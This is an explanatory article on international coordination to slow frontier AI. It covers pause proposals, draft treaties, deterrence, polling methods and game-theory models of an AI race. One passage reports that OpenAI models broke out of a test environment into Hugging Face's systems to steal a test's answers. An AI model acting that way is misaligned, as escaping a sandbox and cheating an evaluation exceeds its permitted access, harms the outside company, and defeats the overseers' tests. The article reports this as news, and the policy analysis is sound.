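# International coordination on AI development, and public support for national control

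## What is international coordination on AI, and how does it differ from a pause?

International coordination on artificial intelligence (AI) is an arrangement in which two or more states agree to change how developers in their territory build AI, each on condition that the others do so too. The change may be slight, such as sharing reports of accidents, or drastic, such as halting the training of new models. Debate centres on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. This excludes programs that only read X-rays or play chess. The frontier moves quickly. In March 2023 it was roughly OpenAI's GPT-4, which is no longer a frontier model. Few companies build frontier models. The best known of these "frontier labs" are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Chinese developers compete with them.

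People who worry about frontier AI fear that someone will use a model to mount cyberattacks or make biological weapons, or that developers will lose control of a system with goals they did not intend. Because these dangers cross borders, a country that restrains its own laboratories is still exposed to what laboratories elsewhere build. It may also fall behind other countries commercially and militarily. These concerns have led to interest in agreements between states.

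### Stopping or slowing, alone or together

The proposals differ in whether AI development stops, slows down or continues under rules, and in whom they bind besides the state or company that adopts them.

| | Acting alone | Acting together |
|---|---|---|
| **Development stops** | Unilateral pause: one state or company halts frontier development whatever others do | Coordinated pause: several states accept a halt together |
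| **Development slows** | One company delays its next model | States agree on a limit to the speed of progress |
| **Development continues under rules** | One government tests models before their release | States adopt the same tests and check one another |

National control means rules for AI that one's own government makes and enforces, with no binding commitment to other states. It belongs in the left-hand column but can sit in any row, because the term doesn't specify how strict the rules are. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported that in mid-2026 Anthropic suspended two of its models for several weeks to comply with American export controls, and officials made OpenAI delay the full release of another model. These were fairly forceful uses of national control. A government that banned frontier training at home, regardless of what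 happened abroad, would be exercising national control and imposing a unilateral pause at the same time.

Under a treaty, each state might still write its own laws and employ its own inspectors, so coordination does not require a world regulator. It differs from national control in that states make promises to each other and have some means of verification, or checking that the others keep their word.

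International coordination on AI can include a pause, though a coordinated pause is a demanding form of it. Whether countries act alone or together is a separate choice from whether they stop development or continue it under shared limits. Someone can therefore consistently favour a joint pause and oppose a unilateral one.

Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, took roughly that position in June 2026. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote that one lab could pause immediately but would accomplish much less, since the main effect would be to change who leads. In their view, a meaningful pause needs several well-resourced labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions, with each able to verify that the others have stopped. The parties would also have to agree in advance on what triggers the pause, what lifts it and who adjudicates.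 Favaro and Clark expected that Anthropic would slow down or temporarily pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did so. They acknowledged that this conditional offer commits Anthropic to little until somebody builds the means to verify a pause, and they committed the company to research on those means.

Companies can coordinate with each other without any coordination between countries. If every American lab agreed to slow down, for example, their agreement would not bind Chinese developers or any government, so the United States would still be acting alone.

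### From the 2023 letter to the autumn of 2026

The idea of a pause reached a wide public in March 2023 through *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies. Its signatories called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable" and to include all key actors, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs could not arrange this quickly. The best-known call for a pause was therefore also a call for coordination, first among companies, with governments stepping in if that failed.

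The institute explained the details a week later in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). Products already on the market could stay there, and most AI research could continue. Regulators might set the limit by the amount of computation used to train a model, a rough proxy for how powerful the model is. To the objection that other countries would catch up, the institute replied that six months was too short for that. This argument is weaker for a longer pause, and the institute conceded in the same document that the safety and governance work the pause was meant to allow would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months".

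More than 30,000 people, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, signed the Future of Life Institute's letter calling for a pause, but the leading labs did not pause. Max Tegmark, the institute's co-founder, had not expected the letter to stop them. Six months later, he told The Guardian (2023) that executives were locked in a "race to the bottom".

Some of those executives have since become open to slowing down, though not to stopping. Their main reason is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of designing their successors, so each generation may arrive faster than the last. In June 2026 *Built for broad benefit*, by OpenAI's chief executive and chief scientist (Altman and Pachocki, 2026), called for an international organisation that could, among other things, slow frontier development when needed. In July more than 1,200 employees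 of AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", after OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, to steal the answers to a test they were taking. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause"; they wanted the option of slowing later.

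The turn came on Saturday, September 12, 2026. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models, and added that "pacing does not mean halting". Amodei set out three steps:

1. Each company gives independent evaluators continuing access, much like that of an employee, so that outsiders can confirm it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic committed itself to this at once, whatever its rivals did.
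2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law would otherwise stand in the way.
3. The United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, above all China.

Only the third step clearly requires coordination between rival states, and Amodei's proposals for it ranged from a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses to a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Amodei remained dismissive of the 2023 letter, arguing that models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from extra time, and that studying them to understand later ones would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

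Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Musk, Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had endorsed the essay's general direction within nine hours. They did not specify how slow development should be.

President Donald Trump responded the next day, during a visit to Ireland. He accepted that there could be some guardrails but blamed unnamed "negative forces" for the warnings. He said the United States was ahead of China and added, "I want to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). David Sacks, an investor who co-chairs a White House advisory council, argued instead that if company heads feared superintelligence, they could simply agree among themselves not to build it.

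Trump's objection is strongest against a slowdown by America alone, and Amodei partly agrees with him there. Amodei wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China. If that lead were six months, to take an invented figure, American labs could spend up to six extra months making their next model safe, but a seventh would put them behind. A mutual slowdown is different because both sides give up speed, so the gap between them need not shrink. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic in alarm, urged a mutual slowdown in television interviews the same weekend. Trump would need a further argument to reject one, such as that China would cheat or that America gains more from racing ahead than from keeping its present lead, but he made neither argument in his brief remarks.

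Experts who spoke to Forlini (2026) for *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* did not expect Chinese President Xi Jinping's White House visit, due later that month, to lead to a slowdown. The White House then took the more modest approach of working towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Amodei welcomed these steps in November in a sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which also describes stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable". In June, by contrast, Favaro and Clark had wanted the world to have the option of a temporary pause. Even people at the same company can therefore support coordination but disagree about whether development should ever stop.

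### How to read a survey about AI rules

Any agreement needs domestic support to last, so voters' views matter. Most of the evidence about those views comes from surveys, and small differences in method can change what an answer means.

A representative sample is a group of respondents with the same make-up as the population. The most reliable way to get one is to draw people at random from a list that covers nearly everyone. Cheaper online surveys recruit volunteers and then give more weight to underrepresented groups, which works well only if the volunteers resemble the people who never sign up.

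A poll's margin of error shows how far its result may differ from the true figure by chance. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported on a poll of 2,140 American adults with a margin of 2.9 percentage points. In that poll, 64% called AI development too fast, so the figure for all adults was probably between about 61% and 67%. By convention, "probably" means that the method captures the true figure 95 times in 100. The margin is larger for smaller groups, such as Republicans alone. It also nearly doubles for the gap between two leading answers, so a lead of 48% to 45% in a poll of this size could be due to chance. The margin doesn't account for bias from slanted questions, which surveying more people doesn't fix.

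The same pollsters asked how important various goals were for the government. About eight in ten adults rated keeping AI under human control as extremely or very important, and slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China. Respondents didn't have to choose between goals, so the ratings show what people care about but not how many would accept a Chinese lead in return for more control.

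A trade-off question includes a possible downside of a policy in its wording, such as "Should our country limit frontier AI even if this lets China move ahead?" The answers come closer to the choice a government faces, but the question presents the downside as a fact, and people dispute whether limits would have that effect. In a forced-choice question, respondents must pick one of two options and cannot answer "both" or "don't know". This reveals weak leanings that people would otherwise not report. It also makes an even split hard to interpret, because a sharply divided public and an indifferent one can both produce a 50-50 result.

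A conjoint experiment is a series of forced choices between packages. Here is an invented pair:

| | Proposal A | Proposal B |
|---|---|---|
| **Who writes the rules** | Our own government | An international body |
| **Who checks compliance** | The companies themselves | Independent inspectors |
| **Delay to new AI products** | None | One year |

Someone who picks B may like the international body, or may dislike it but want the inspectors enough to accept it. A single answer doesn't show which. So a computer randomly chooses the entry in each line of the table for thousands of pairs of proposals. Across all of them, proposals with an international body include inspectors, and delays, about as often as proposals with national rules do. If people still choose the international ones more often, the international body must be the reason.

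If proposals with an international body win 53% of the time and those with national rules win 47%, the effect is six percentage points. That is real but modest, and a popular feature elsewhere in the package could easily outweigh it. Conjoint experiments measure how far a feature moves choices on average, which is useful to anyone designing an agreement, but they do not count supporters. The 53% therefore does not mean that 53% of people want international rules. The result would look much the same if one respondent in eight always chose the international proposal when only one of the two was international, and everyone else ignored that feature.

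## What agreements between states have been proposed?

Draft agreements on frontier AI published since 2023 differ on what to limit, what brings the limit into force, who inspects, what happens to a state that breaks the rules, and what the leading country must give up. Some would have the United States and China stop training larger models immediately. Others would prepare a halt but use it only if tests went badly, and still others would reward careful countries with chips. One well-known strategy relies on the threat of sabotage and needs no treaty.

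Many of these ideas have precedents in plans to control nuclear weapons, as *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out. The parallel rests mostly on hardware. A frontier model needs thousands of specialised chips that only a few companies can manufacture, much as a bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which is hard to make and hide.

### A cap on computing power

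Training an AI model takes a vast number of calculations, which adjust the model's internal settings. Engineers count these in floating-point operations (FLOP), and a model trained with more of them is usually more capable. A treaty can therefore set a limit in FLOP, and inspectors can check compliance by monitoring the chips that do the calculations.

*Taking control* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) proposed banning training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, regulating those between a lower "danger threshold" and that limit, and leaving smaller runs unrestricted. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), a draft from the following month, put a moratorium into treaty language and borrowed principles from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention.

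A much fuller version came two years later from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit whose researchers expect artificial superintelligence to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with current methods. By superintelligence they mean AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would sort training into three bands:

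- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, the treaty bans training.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, developers need approval, and inspectors monitor the work.
- Below 10²² FLOP, developers need no permission.

These strict limits would apply from the day the agreement took effect, whether or not any model had proved dangerous. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so the treaty would forbid anyone from training a comparable model in the same way. People could keep using existing models.

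Inspectors would start with the chips. Intelligence agencies and police in member countries would locate existing ones, and the coalition would track new ones from the factory. Nobody could keep more computing power than that of 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) outside a monitored facility. The limit is this low so that a secret cluster just under it could break the treaty only very slowly. An H100 running at half its top speed performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 16 of them, performing 1.6 × 10¹⁶, would need about 6 × 10⁷ seconds, or two years, to reach 10²⁴ FLOP.

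That margin shrinks as methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. If the trend continued for four years, a run at the cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve what had taken 81 times as much computation at the start. Single inventions can also bring sudden jumps. By one estimate they cite, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of progress on that trend.

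The draft also restricts research. Members would ban work that advances towards superintelligence or that would defeat the inspections, but would allow narrow applications such as self-driving cars. They would enforce the ban through interviews, whistleblower programmes and ordinary intelligence work, aimed at the thousands or tens of thousands of people with the relevant skills.

An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. Violators would face diplomatic pressure and sanctions, and if those failed, other states could disrupt their projects by any means available. States that stayed outside the agreement would find it hard to buy chips or chipmaking equipment. The halt might last decades. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting it once researchers have a years-long record of solving alignment problems, which concern getting AI systems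 to pursue the goals their developers intend.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the United States would give up its technological lead and any benefits more capable models would have brought, risk exposing secrets to inspectors, and impose losses on its own industry and financial markets. They say that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company might catch up in around six months. A US–Chinese deal that left out everyone else would probably hold for a couple of years before the next developer caught up.

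The research ban and the tracking of scientists would give governments tools they could turn on their own citizens. Scher and colleagues accept this but consider the present course more dangerous, because if a private company built an obedient superintelligence, perhaps one to ten people would control it. Their argument is most convincing to readers who expect superintelligence soon, because someone who thinks it is fifty years away would be accepting surveillance now to prevent a concentration of power decades later.

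*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book with which the MIRI draft opens, has a similar gap. According to *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), the book argues far less fully for a treaty than for the danger. A reader could accept the danger and still doubt that a treaty is the best way to avert it, or that states must enact one now. On timing, Scher and colleagues argue that nobody can reliably predict when a model will acquire dangerous abilities, and that chips will be harder to track once more countries have them. They also argue that if developers train a model that can automate AI research, inspectors would have to control its use as well as the training of its successors, which would require much more invasive checks.

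The world may be close to that point. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that recursive self-improvement had been driving much faster progress since roughly that summer. Scher and colleagues judged that their draft would be technically sufficient if states adopted it in late 2025, but warned that it might not be if they delayed. An updated version would probably also need rules on the use of models.

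Continuations' 2026 blog post *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* proposes a cruder cap, in which the United States and China would limit how many gigawatts of additional data centres each may build. It argues that AI systems need huge amounts of new capacity to improve themselves quickly. Large construction sites are easier to see than training runs, but under a gigawatt limit companies could still find better methods and use existing data centres for ever more powerful models.

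### A halt that waits for a failed test

A conditional treaty would require much less at the outset. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) recommends one under which models above a computing threshold would be scrutinized rather than banned. Developers would submit these models to evaluations, including red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Public bodies with inside access would do some of the testing. The developers would also undergo audits of their security and management, cloud companies would have to know who was renting their chips, and governments would oversee the chip supply chain.

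AI safety institutes, the government bodies that several countries have created to test models, would set and revise the threshold. A network of these institutes could pause development if it judged the risks unacceptable. Until then, the leading state would give up little beyond some secrecy, but after a failed test it could no longer decide alone when its companies could continue.

Suppose testing shows that a new American model gives novices real help with making a pathogen. Nobody would have trained it under MIRI's cap, but under a conditional treaty the model already exists when the institutes call a halt, and someone may steal it. Testers may also miss the danger. This is the main reason Scher and colleagues give against waiting. The security audits partly address the problem by making theft harder, and the institutes could add other measures to the FLOP threshold if it proved a poor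 guide. Neither step helps much if the tests are unreliable.

Politics could also distort the tests. An American institute that reported a failure would stop American companies while they were ahead, and a Chinese institute would have a motive to find fault with American models. A conditional treaty would depend almost entirely on what triggers it and who adjudicates, two of the terms that Favaro and Clark wanted settled beforehand.

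Some proposals cover only preparations, which a government could make without promising to halt anything. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a "Compute Pause Button", a set of technical and legal mechanisms that would let states prevent training above a critical threshold. In 2026 the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, recommended that the US government use its existing AI dialogue with China to write joint guidelines for rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare verification measures.

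### A slower race under joint supervision

The most discussed new plan of 2026 would slow AI development for years. The AI Futures Project, a research group led by the former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, published it in July as *AI 2040*, a detailed story in which the American and Chinese governments together delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group calls this course of action Plan A and presents it as a recommendation, not a forecast. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the plan calls for a deal between all major powers and a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China, with companies in several countries scaling up slowly.

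Under Plan A, each government would regulate its own companies, without a world regulator, and the other governments could see what those companies were doing. If one side broke the deal, the other could destroy the computing power that the violator had added since signing, either through a remote kill switch or by attacking data centres built in third countries. The United States might build in Mongolia, for example, and China in Canada. An attack there would be less likely to start a world war than an attack on the rival's own soil.

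Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that a shared danger does not settle which country leads. Plan A would appeal to China because Chinese companies would see American algorithms and have time to catch up, and Friedman expects Washington to reject it for that reason. A deal that preserved a decisive American advantage would look to Beijing like containment. The kill switches would reassure a government that fears the other side will cheat, but not one that objects to the terms themselves. The AI Futures Project maintains only that its plan is plausible enough to aim for.

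### A club with chips to share

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes an agreement between the United States and its democratic allies, which could begin without China. It is modeled on President Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, which offered to promote peaceful uses of nuclear technology while reducing its dangers. Members would commit to regulating frontier AI at home, sharing the benefits of safe systems with countries that would otherwise gain little, and acting together to keep non-members from undermining the rules. Their control of the chip supply makes it possible to restrain non-members.

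In the proposed club of states, each member's regulators would supervise its own developers, and no common FLOP limit would be needed. A state that refused the safety rules would struggle to obtain advanced chips. The United States would lose some chip sales, share some of the gains from its lead, and have to keep domestic rules that a future administration might dislike.

The Biden administration's "diffusion rule" sorted countries into tiers with different access to American chips. In a review of what should replace it, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) favoured keeping some form of tiers and using chips to strike deals with undecided countries. It argued that chips are useful for bargaining only while other countries need American ones, and warned that overly tight controls would shut American companies out of major markets and could endanger the country's lead in AI.

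The original Atoms for Peace is a mixed precedent. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, with heavy water from the United States. A chip club could reduce the risk of similar misuse by renting out computing power in data centres that its members control, because members can cut off a tenant but cannot easily recover exported chips.

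A harder problem is how China would view an alliance that excludes it. Amodei proposed a similar alliance of democracies in June 2026, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, and The Decoder, a technology news site, called it Cold War logic. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes how American policy shifted from preventing anyone from misusing AI to slowing China in particular, through export controls that Washington first imposed in October 2022. That history gives Chinese leaders reason to regard a safety club as another way of holding them back.

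Anthropic draws the opposite conclusion in two scenarios for 2028. It expects that safety talks with China are most likely to succeed if the United States has protected its lead in computing power. This is possible, since a state that is far behind may prefer limits on everyone to losing, but it may also decide to build its own chips and wait. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and would profit from tighter controls in either case, so its forecast needs better evidence than a scenario.

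### One laboratory for everyone

The most centralised proposals would put frontier development in a single international project. The usual model is CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, whose member states share the cost of machines that none of them would build alone. Intelsat, which a group of countries founded in 1964 to run communications satellites, is a closer parallel to AI in commercial and strategic value. Members' votes depended on their investment. The United States began with about 61% of the votes, and its share fell as more countries joined.

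A joint laboratory alone could become another competitor in a race, so Miotti and Wasil proposed combining one with a moratorium. Their Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC, would be the only organisation allowed to work above a threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP, which it would set and update. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches people across all kinds of mental work. MAGIC would also oversee the review of developers working between a lower threshold and this one. The leading state would have to give up its own companies' most advanced work, a larger sacrifice than accepting any inspection.

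In 1946 the United States proposed that an international authority own or manage the world's dangerous nuclear facilities. The Soviet Union refused, partly because the Americans would have kept their bombs until the controls were working. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* predicts that an international AI monopoly would face some of the same obstacles. For instance, American labs would still have their best models when a joint international laboratory opened.

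If MAGIC succeeded, its managers would control the most capable AI, with no rival to check them. A government or group of insiders that captured the laboratory would gain a monopoly. The MAGIC proposal calls for member states to support the project collectively and share its benefits fairly, and its supporters could add that private companies are already trying to build the same technology with far less public control. That is a fair answer to anyone who thinks some organisation will soon build such systems anyway, but it is weaker against MIRI's position that nobody should build them yet. Scher and colleagues mention a globally monitored project only as a possibility at the end of a long halt.

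Weighted voting, as at Intelsat, would make it easier for the United States to join, but would give smaller members little protection if the United States misused the laboratory. One vote per country, as at CERN, would protect smaller members better but make the United States less likely to join.

### Deterrence without a treaty

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang argue that a state would sabotage a rival's AI project rather than let the rival reach superintelligence first. They call the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

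Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a state holds back because it expects that an aggressive bid for dominance would provoke an attack, not because it has signed a limit. States monitor each other through spies instead of inspectors. The attacks could begin with covert interference in a training run and escalate through cyberattacks to missile strikes on data centres. The leading state gives up its hope of winning outright and has to accept that foreign agents are inside its laboratories. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang combine MAIM with efforts to keep chips and dangerous models away from terrorists, and with ordinary economic competition.

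Nuclear deterrence works partly because everyone can recognise a nuclear attack. There is no such clear sign that a rival's AI project has become intolerable. A government would have to decide whether to bomb a data centre based on intelligence about software, and it could strike too late or strike a harmless project. The target might then retaliate. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest that rivals reduce the danger by making clear in advance how they would escalate, building data centres far from cities and allowing some inspections. They also argue that mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), in which states deter each other's AI projects by threatening to sabotage them, already describes the position of the major powers.

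These remedies bring deterrence much closer to a treaty, because two governments that had explained their red lines to each other and admitted inspectors would have an agreement in most respects. The MIRI draft also keeps sabotage as a last resort, but has the advantage that the parties would have defined a violation in writing before anyone attacked.

### What middle powers could start

A race between the United States and China exposes other countries to its risks while giving them little control. Some of these countries do have leverage. The Netherlands, for example, is home to ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips.

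*How Middle Powers May Prevent the Development of Artificial Superintelligence* (Amadori, Alfour et al., 2025) proposes that middle powers form a coalition without waiting for the superpowers. Members would renounce superintelligence and use trade restrictions to press other countries to do the same, with the pressure growing as more countries joined. But many middle powers depend on the United States for defence or on China for trade, and either could punish the first few to join. A large coalition could withstand this better, but the first members would have to take the risk before it existed.

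Middle powers' existing commitments give such a plan little to build on. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that eight of the twenty had negotiated or signed the Council of Europe's AI convention, but that the convention gave them no duties specific to general-purpose models. IFP suggests a more modest first step, which middle powers could take without confronting anyone. Countries with national AI institutes would work together on safety guidelines and on the technical skills needed for verification.

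### What Amodei asks of governments

Amodei's two pacing essays are closer to a political programme than to a draft treaty. In the September essay, he proposes three steps, which include having governments require every frontier company to match Anthropic's promise to admit independent evaluators, whom he calls "embedded".

The sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, focuses on American law. Amodei wants Congress to require risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and measures to pace the frontier as a whole. The speed limit is a waiting period before a company may use a new frontier model to help build the next one. Amodei proposed 60 to 90 days for the law, whereas Anthropic adopted 14 days for itself, according to *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026).

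Amodei wants the United States to seek safety coordination with China while maintaining export controls. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports three bills on Amodei's list, the MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security proposals. Combining coordination with export controls has the same weakness as the chip club, because China would have to cooperate with a country that is trying to keep it behind.

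Other critics reject the premises. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". Bauschard argues that Amodei does not explain how a small advantage in models would become military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter. If the danger is smaller than Amodei thinks, democracies can safely slow down by more than their lead.

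Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks why anyone should let the industry police itself, and points out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Karpf replied in a newsletter, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. In his November essay, Amodei partly meets this criticism by calling for binding law, although this would not bind developers in China. He adds that compliance should not shield companies from lawsuits and that US states should mostly be free to set stricter rules.

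In early December, Amodei backed a pause in frontier development only as part of a verifiable global freeze that included China, according to *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026). *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that he also doubted such an agreement could last. He preferred a mixture of national regulation, chip export controls and limits on distillation, the practice of training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Governments can adopt all of these without a treaty, so in practice his programme relies on national control, and a binding deal with China remains a hope for later.

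### The proposals side by side

| Proposal | What it limits | When the limit applies | Who inspects | What happens to a violator | What the leading state gives up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Computing cap** (MIRI) | Large training runs and some research | From the start | Coalition inspectors and national intelligence agencies | Sanctions, then disruption of its project | Its lead and the benefits of stronger models |
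| **Conditional treaty** | Models that fail safety tests | After a failed test | AI safety institutes and auditors | A pause on development | Control over when its companies may continue |
| **Verified slowdown** (Plan A) | The speed of progress | From the start | Each government checks the others | Rivals destroy its new computing power | Secrecy and much of its lead |
| **Chip club** (Chips for Peace) | Members' developers, and outsiders' access to chips | On joining or staying out | Each member's own regulators | Loss of access to chips | Some chip sales and freedom to deregulate |
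| **Joint laboratory** (MAGIC) | All frontier work outside the laboratory | From the start | The laboratory and member states | Left largely open | Its companies' frontier programmes |
| **Deterrence** (MAIM) | Bids for dominance | When a rival feels threatened | Spies | Sabotage, possibly military attack | The chance to win outright |
| **Middle-power coalition** | Superintelligence projects anywhere | For members, on joining | Members | Trade restrictions | Nothing, until the pressure works |
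| **Pacing** (Amodei) | The rate at which AI improves AI | When national law takes effect | Embedded evaluators | Legal penalties at home | Some speed, up to the size of its lead |

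## When would a state gain by joining, and how could cheating be caught?

Each of these agreements would require its members to give something up, so a government will join only if it expects to be better off as a member. Whether it is better off depends partly on what its rival chooses. Game theory, the mathematical study of such interdependent decisions, helps explain why two states can gain by restraining themselves together when either would lose by doing so alone.

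### Two states and two choices

Suppose two states can each restrain their frontier developers or let them race. The points below are invented and represent how well each state does overall.

| | **B restrains** | **B races** |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3 each | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **A races** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | 1 each |

If B shows restraint, A gets 3 by doing the same but 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by showing restraint and 1 by racing. A does better by racing either way, and so does B. So both race and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both showed restraint. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise alone doesn't solve it, because each state would still gain by breaking its word.

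*A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), written for the American research organisation RAND, models a similar choice. Two countries each choose between a baseline strategy and a faster one that gives less priority to safety. They can get stuck in a position where neither gains by changing strategy alone but both would gain by changing together. Cooperation becomes more stable when the perceived downsides of rushing outweigh the advantage of coming first.

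The example assumes that both states are better off with mutual restraint than with a mutual race. People who expect great benefits from faster AI would dispute that. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a game in which two players each earn 2 points per round if both cut corners, but only 1 if both play safe. Mutual safety leaves them better off over the whole race only if the risk that builds up from unsafe play can exceed about 13%. If it cannot, they have no reason to want an agreement.

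### When a race endangers both sides

Now suppose that if one or both states race, there is a 20% chance of a disaster in which each state loses 10 points. Each state's average score then falls by 2 points in every case except mutual restraint.

| | **B restrains** | **B races** |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3 each | A gets −2, B gets 2 |
| **A races** | A gets 2, B gets −2 | −1 each |

Racing against a restrained rival now yields 2, less than the 3 from mutual restraint, so neither state wants to break a deal that it trusts the other to keep. But if A expects B to race, A still does better by racing (−1) than by restraining itself (−2). Katzke and Futerman, in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), call this a trust dilemma and argue that it describes a race to superintelligence better than the prisoner's dilemma does.

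With these numbers, A should restrain itself if it thinks B is more than 50% likely to do the same. If the chance of disaster were 30%, A would need to be only about 33% sure that B would restrain itself. If the chance were below 10%, A would do better to race even if it were certain of B's restraint. For example, a government that puts the danger at 5% expects 3.5 points from racing against a restrained rival, compared with 3 if it also restrains itself. Two governments can therefore disagree about a treaty simply because they estimate the danger differently.

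Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach a similar result in a model where two firms can change speed at any moment while safety research advances steadily. The risk of disaster grows as the leading firm's technology moves further beyond what safety research can handle. If the risk is low, both firms race. If it is high, racing at full speed is no longer stable, and the firms can hold each other to a safer pace. At intermediate risk, either outcome can last, as in the second table. Faster safety research favours the safer pace, but even very fast research does not rule out a race. The model is of profit-seeking firms, though Fudenberg and Koh think it might also apply to the United States and China.

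### Making cheating a bad bet

Many governments will not accept that a race is so dangerous, but an agreement between them can still hold if cheats expect to be caught and punished.

In the first table, without the disaster, a state that cheats on a restrained rival gets 4 points, while one that keeps the agreement gets 3. If inspectors detect a violation with probability p and the penalty is F points, the cheating state can expect 4 − pF, so restraint is the better choice when pF is greater than 1. If inspectors catch half of all violations, a penalty of just over 2 points is enough. If they catch one in ten, the penalty must exceed 10 points, far more than any payoff in the table.

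The same condition deters A from racing if A suspects that B is cheating, because racing then yields 1 − pF, which is below the 0 that A gets by restraining. Good verification can therefore replace trust. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* argues for building the technology because it could let the two governments slow down without naively trusting one another.

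False alarms weaken the incentive to comply. If inspectors wrongly accuse an honest state with probability f, that state also faces an expected penalty, so deterring cheating requires (p − f)F > 1. With a penalty of 4, a 40% chance of catching a cheat would be enough if inspectors never accused honest states, but not if they accused one in five.

The penalty must also arrive in time. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide new abilities until they release them. A longer delay makes it harder still, because a cheat can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. A state that secretly built a decisive weapon might be able to ignore sanctions. Other members must also be willing to punish a cheat. Sanctions on the United States or China would hurt the countries that imposed them, and a potential cheat would take that into account.

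### Why leaders and followers value the same cap differently

So far each state has cared only about its own points. The realist political scientist Joseph Grieco argued that states also worry about relative gains, meaning what they gain compared with a rival, because a partner may later become an enemy.

Suppose each state values each point of lead over its rival at an extra half point. In the dangerous version of the example, a state that races alone gets 2 while its rival gets −2. Its lead of 4 adds 2, for a total of 4, which is more than the 3 it would get from mutual restraint. The agreement fails even though both states recognize the danger. Any value above a quarter point per point of lead would have the same effect.

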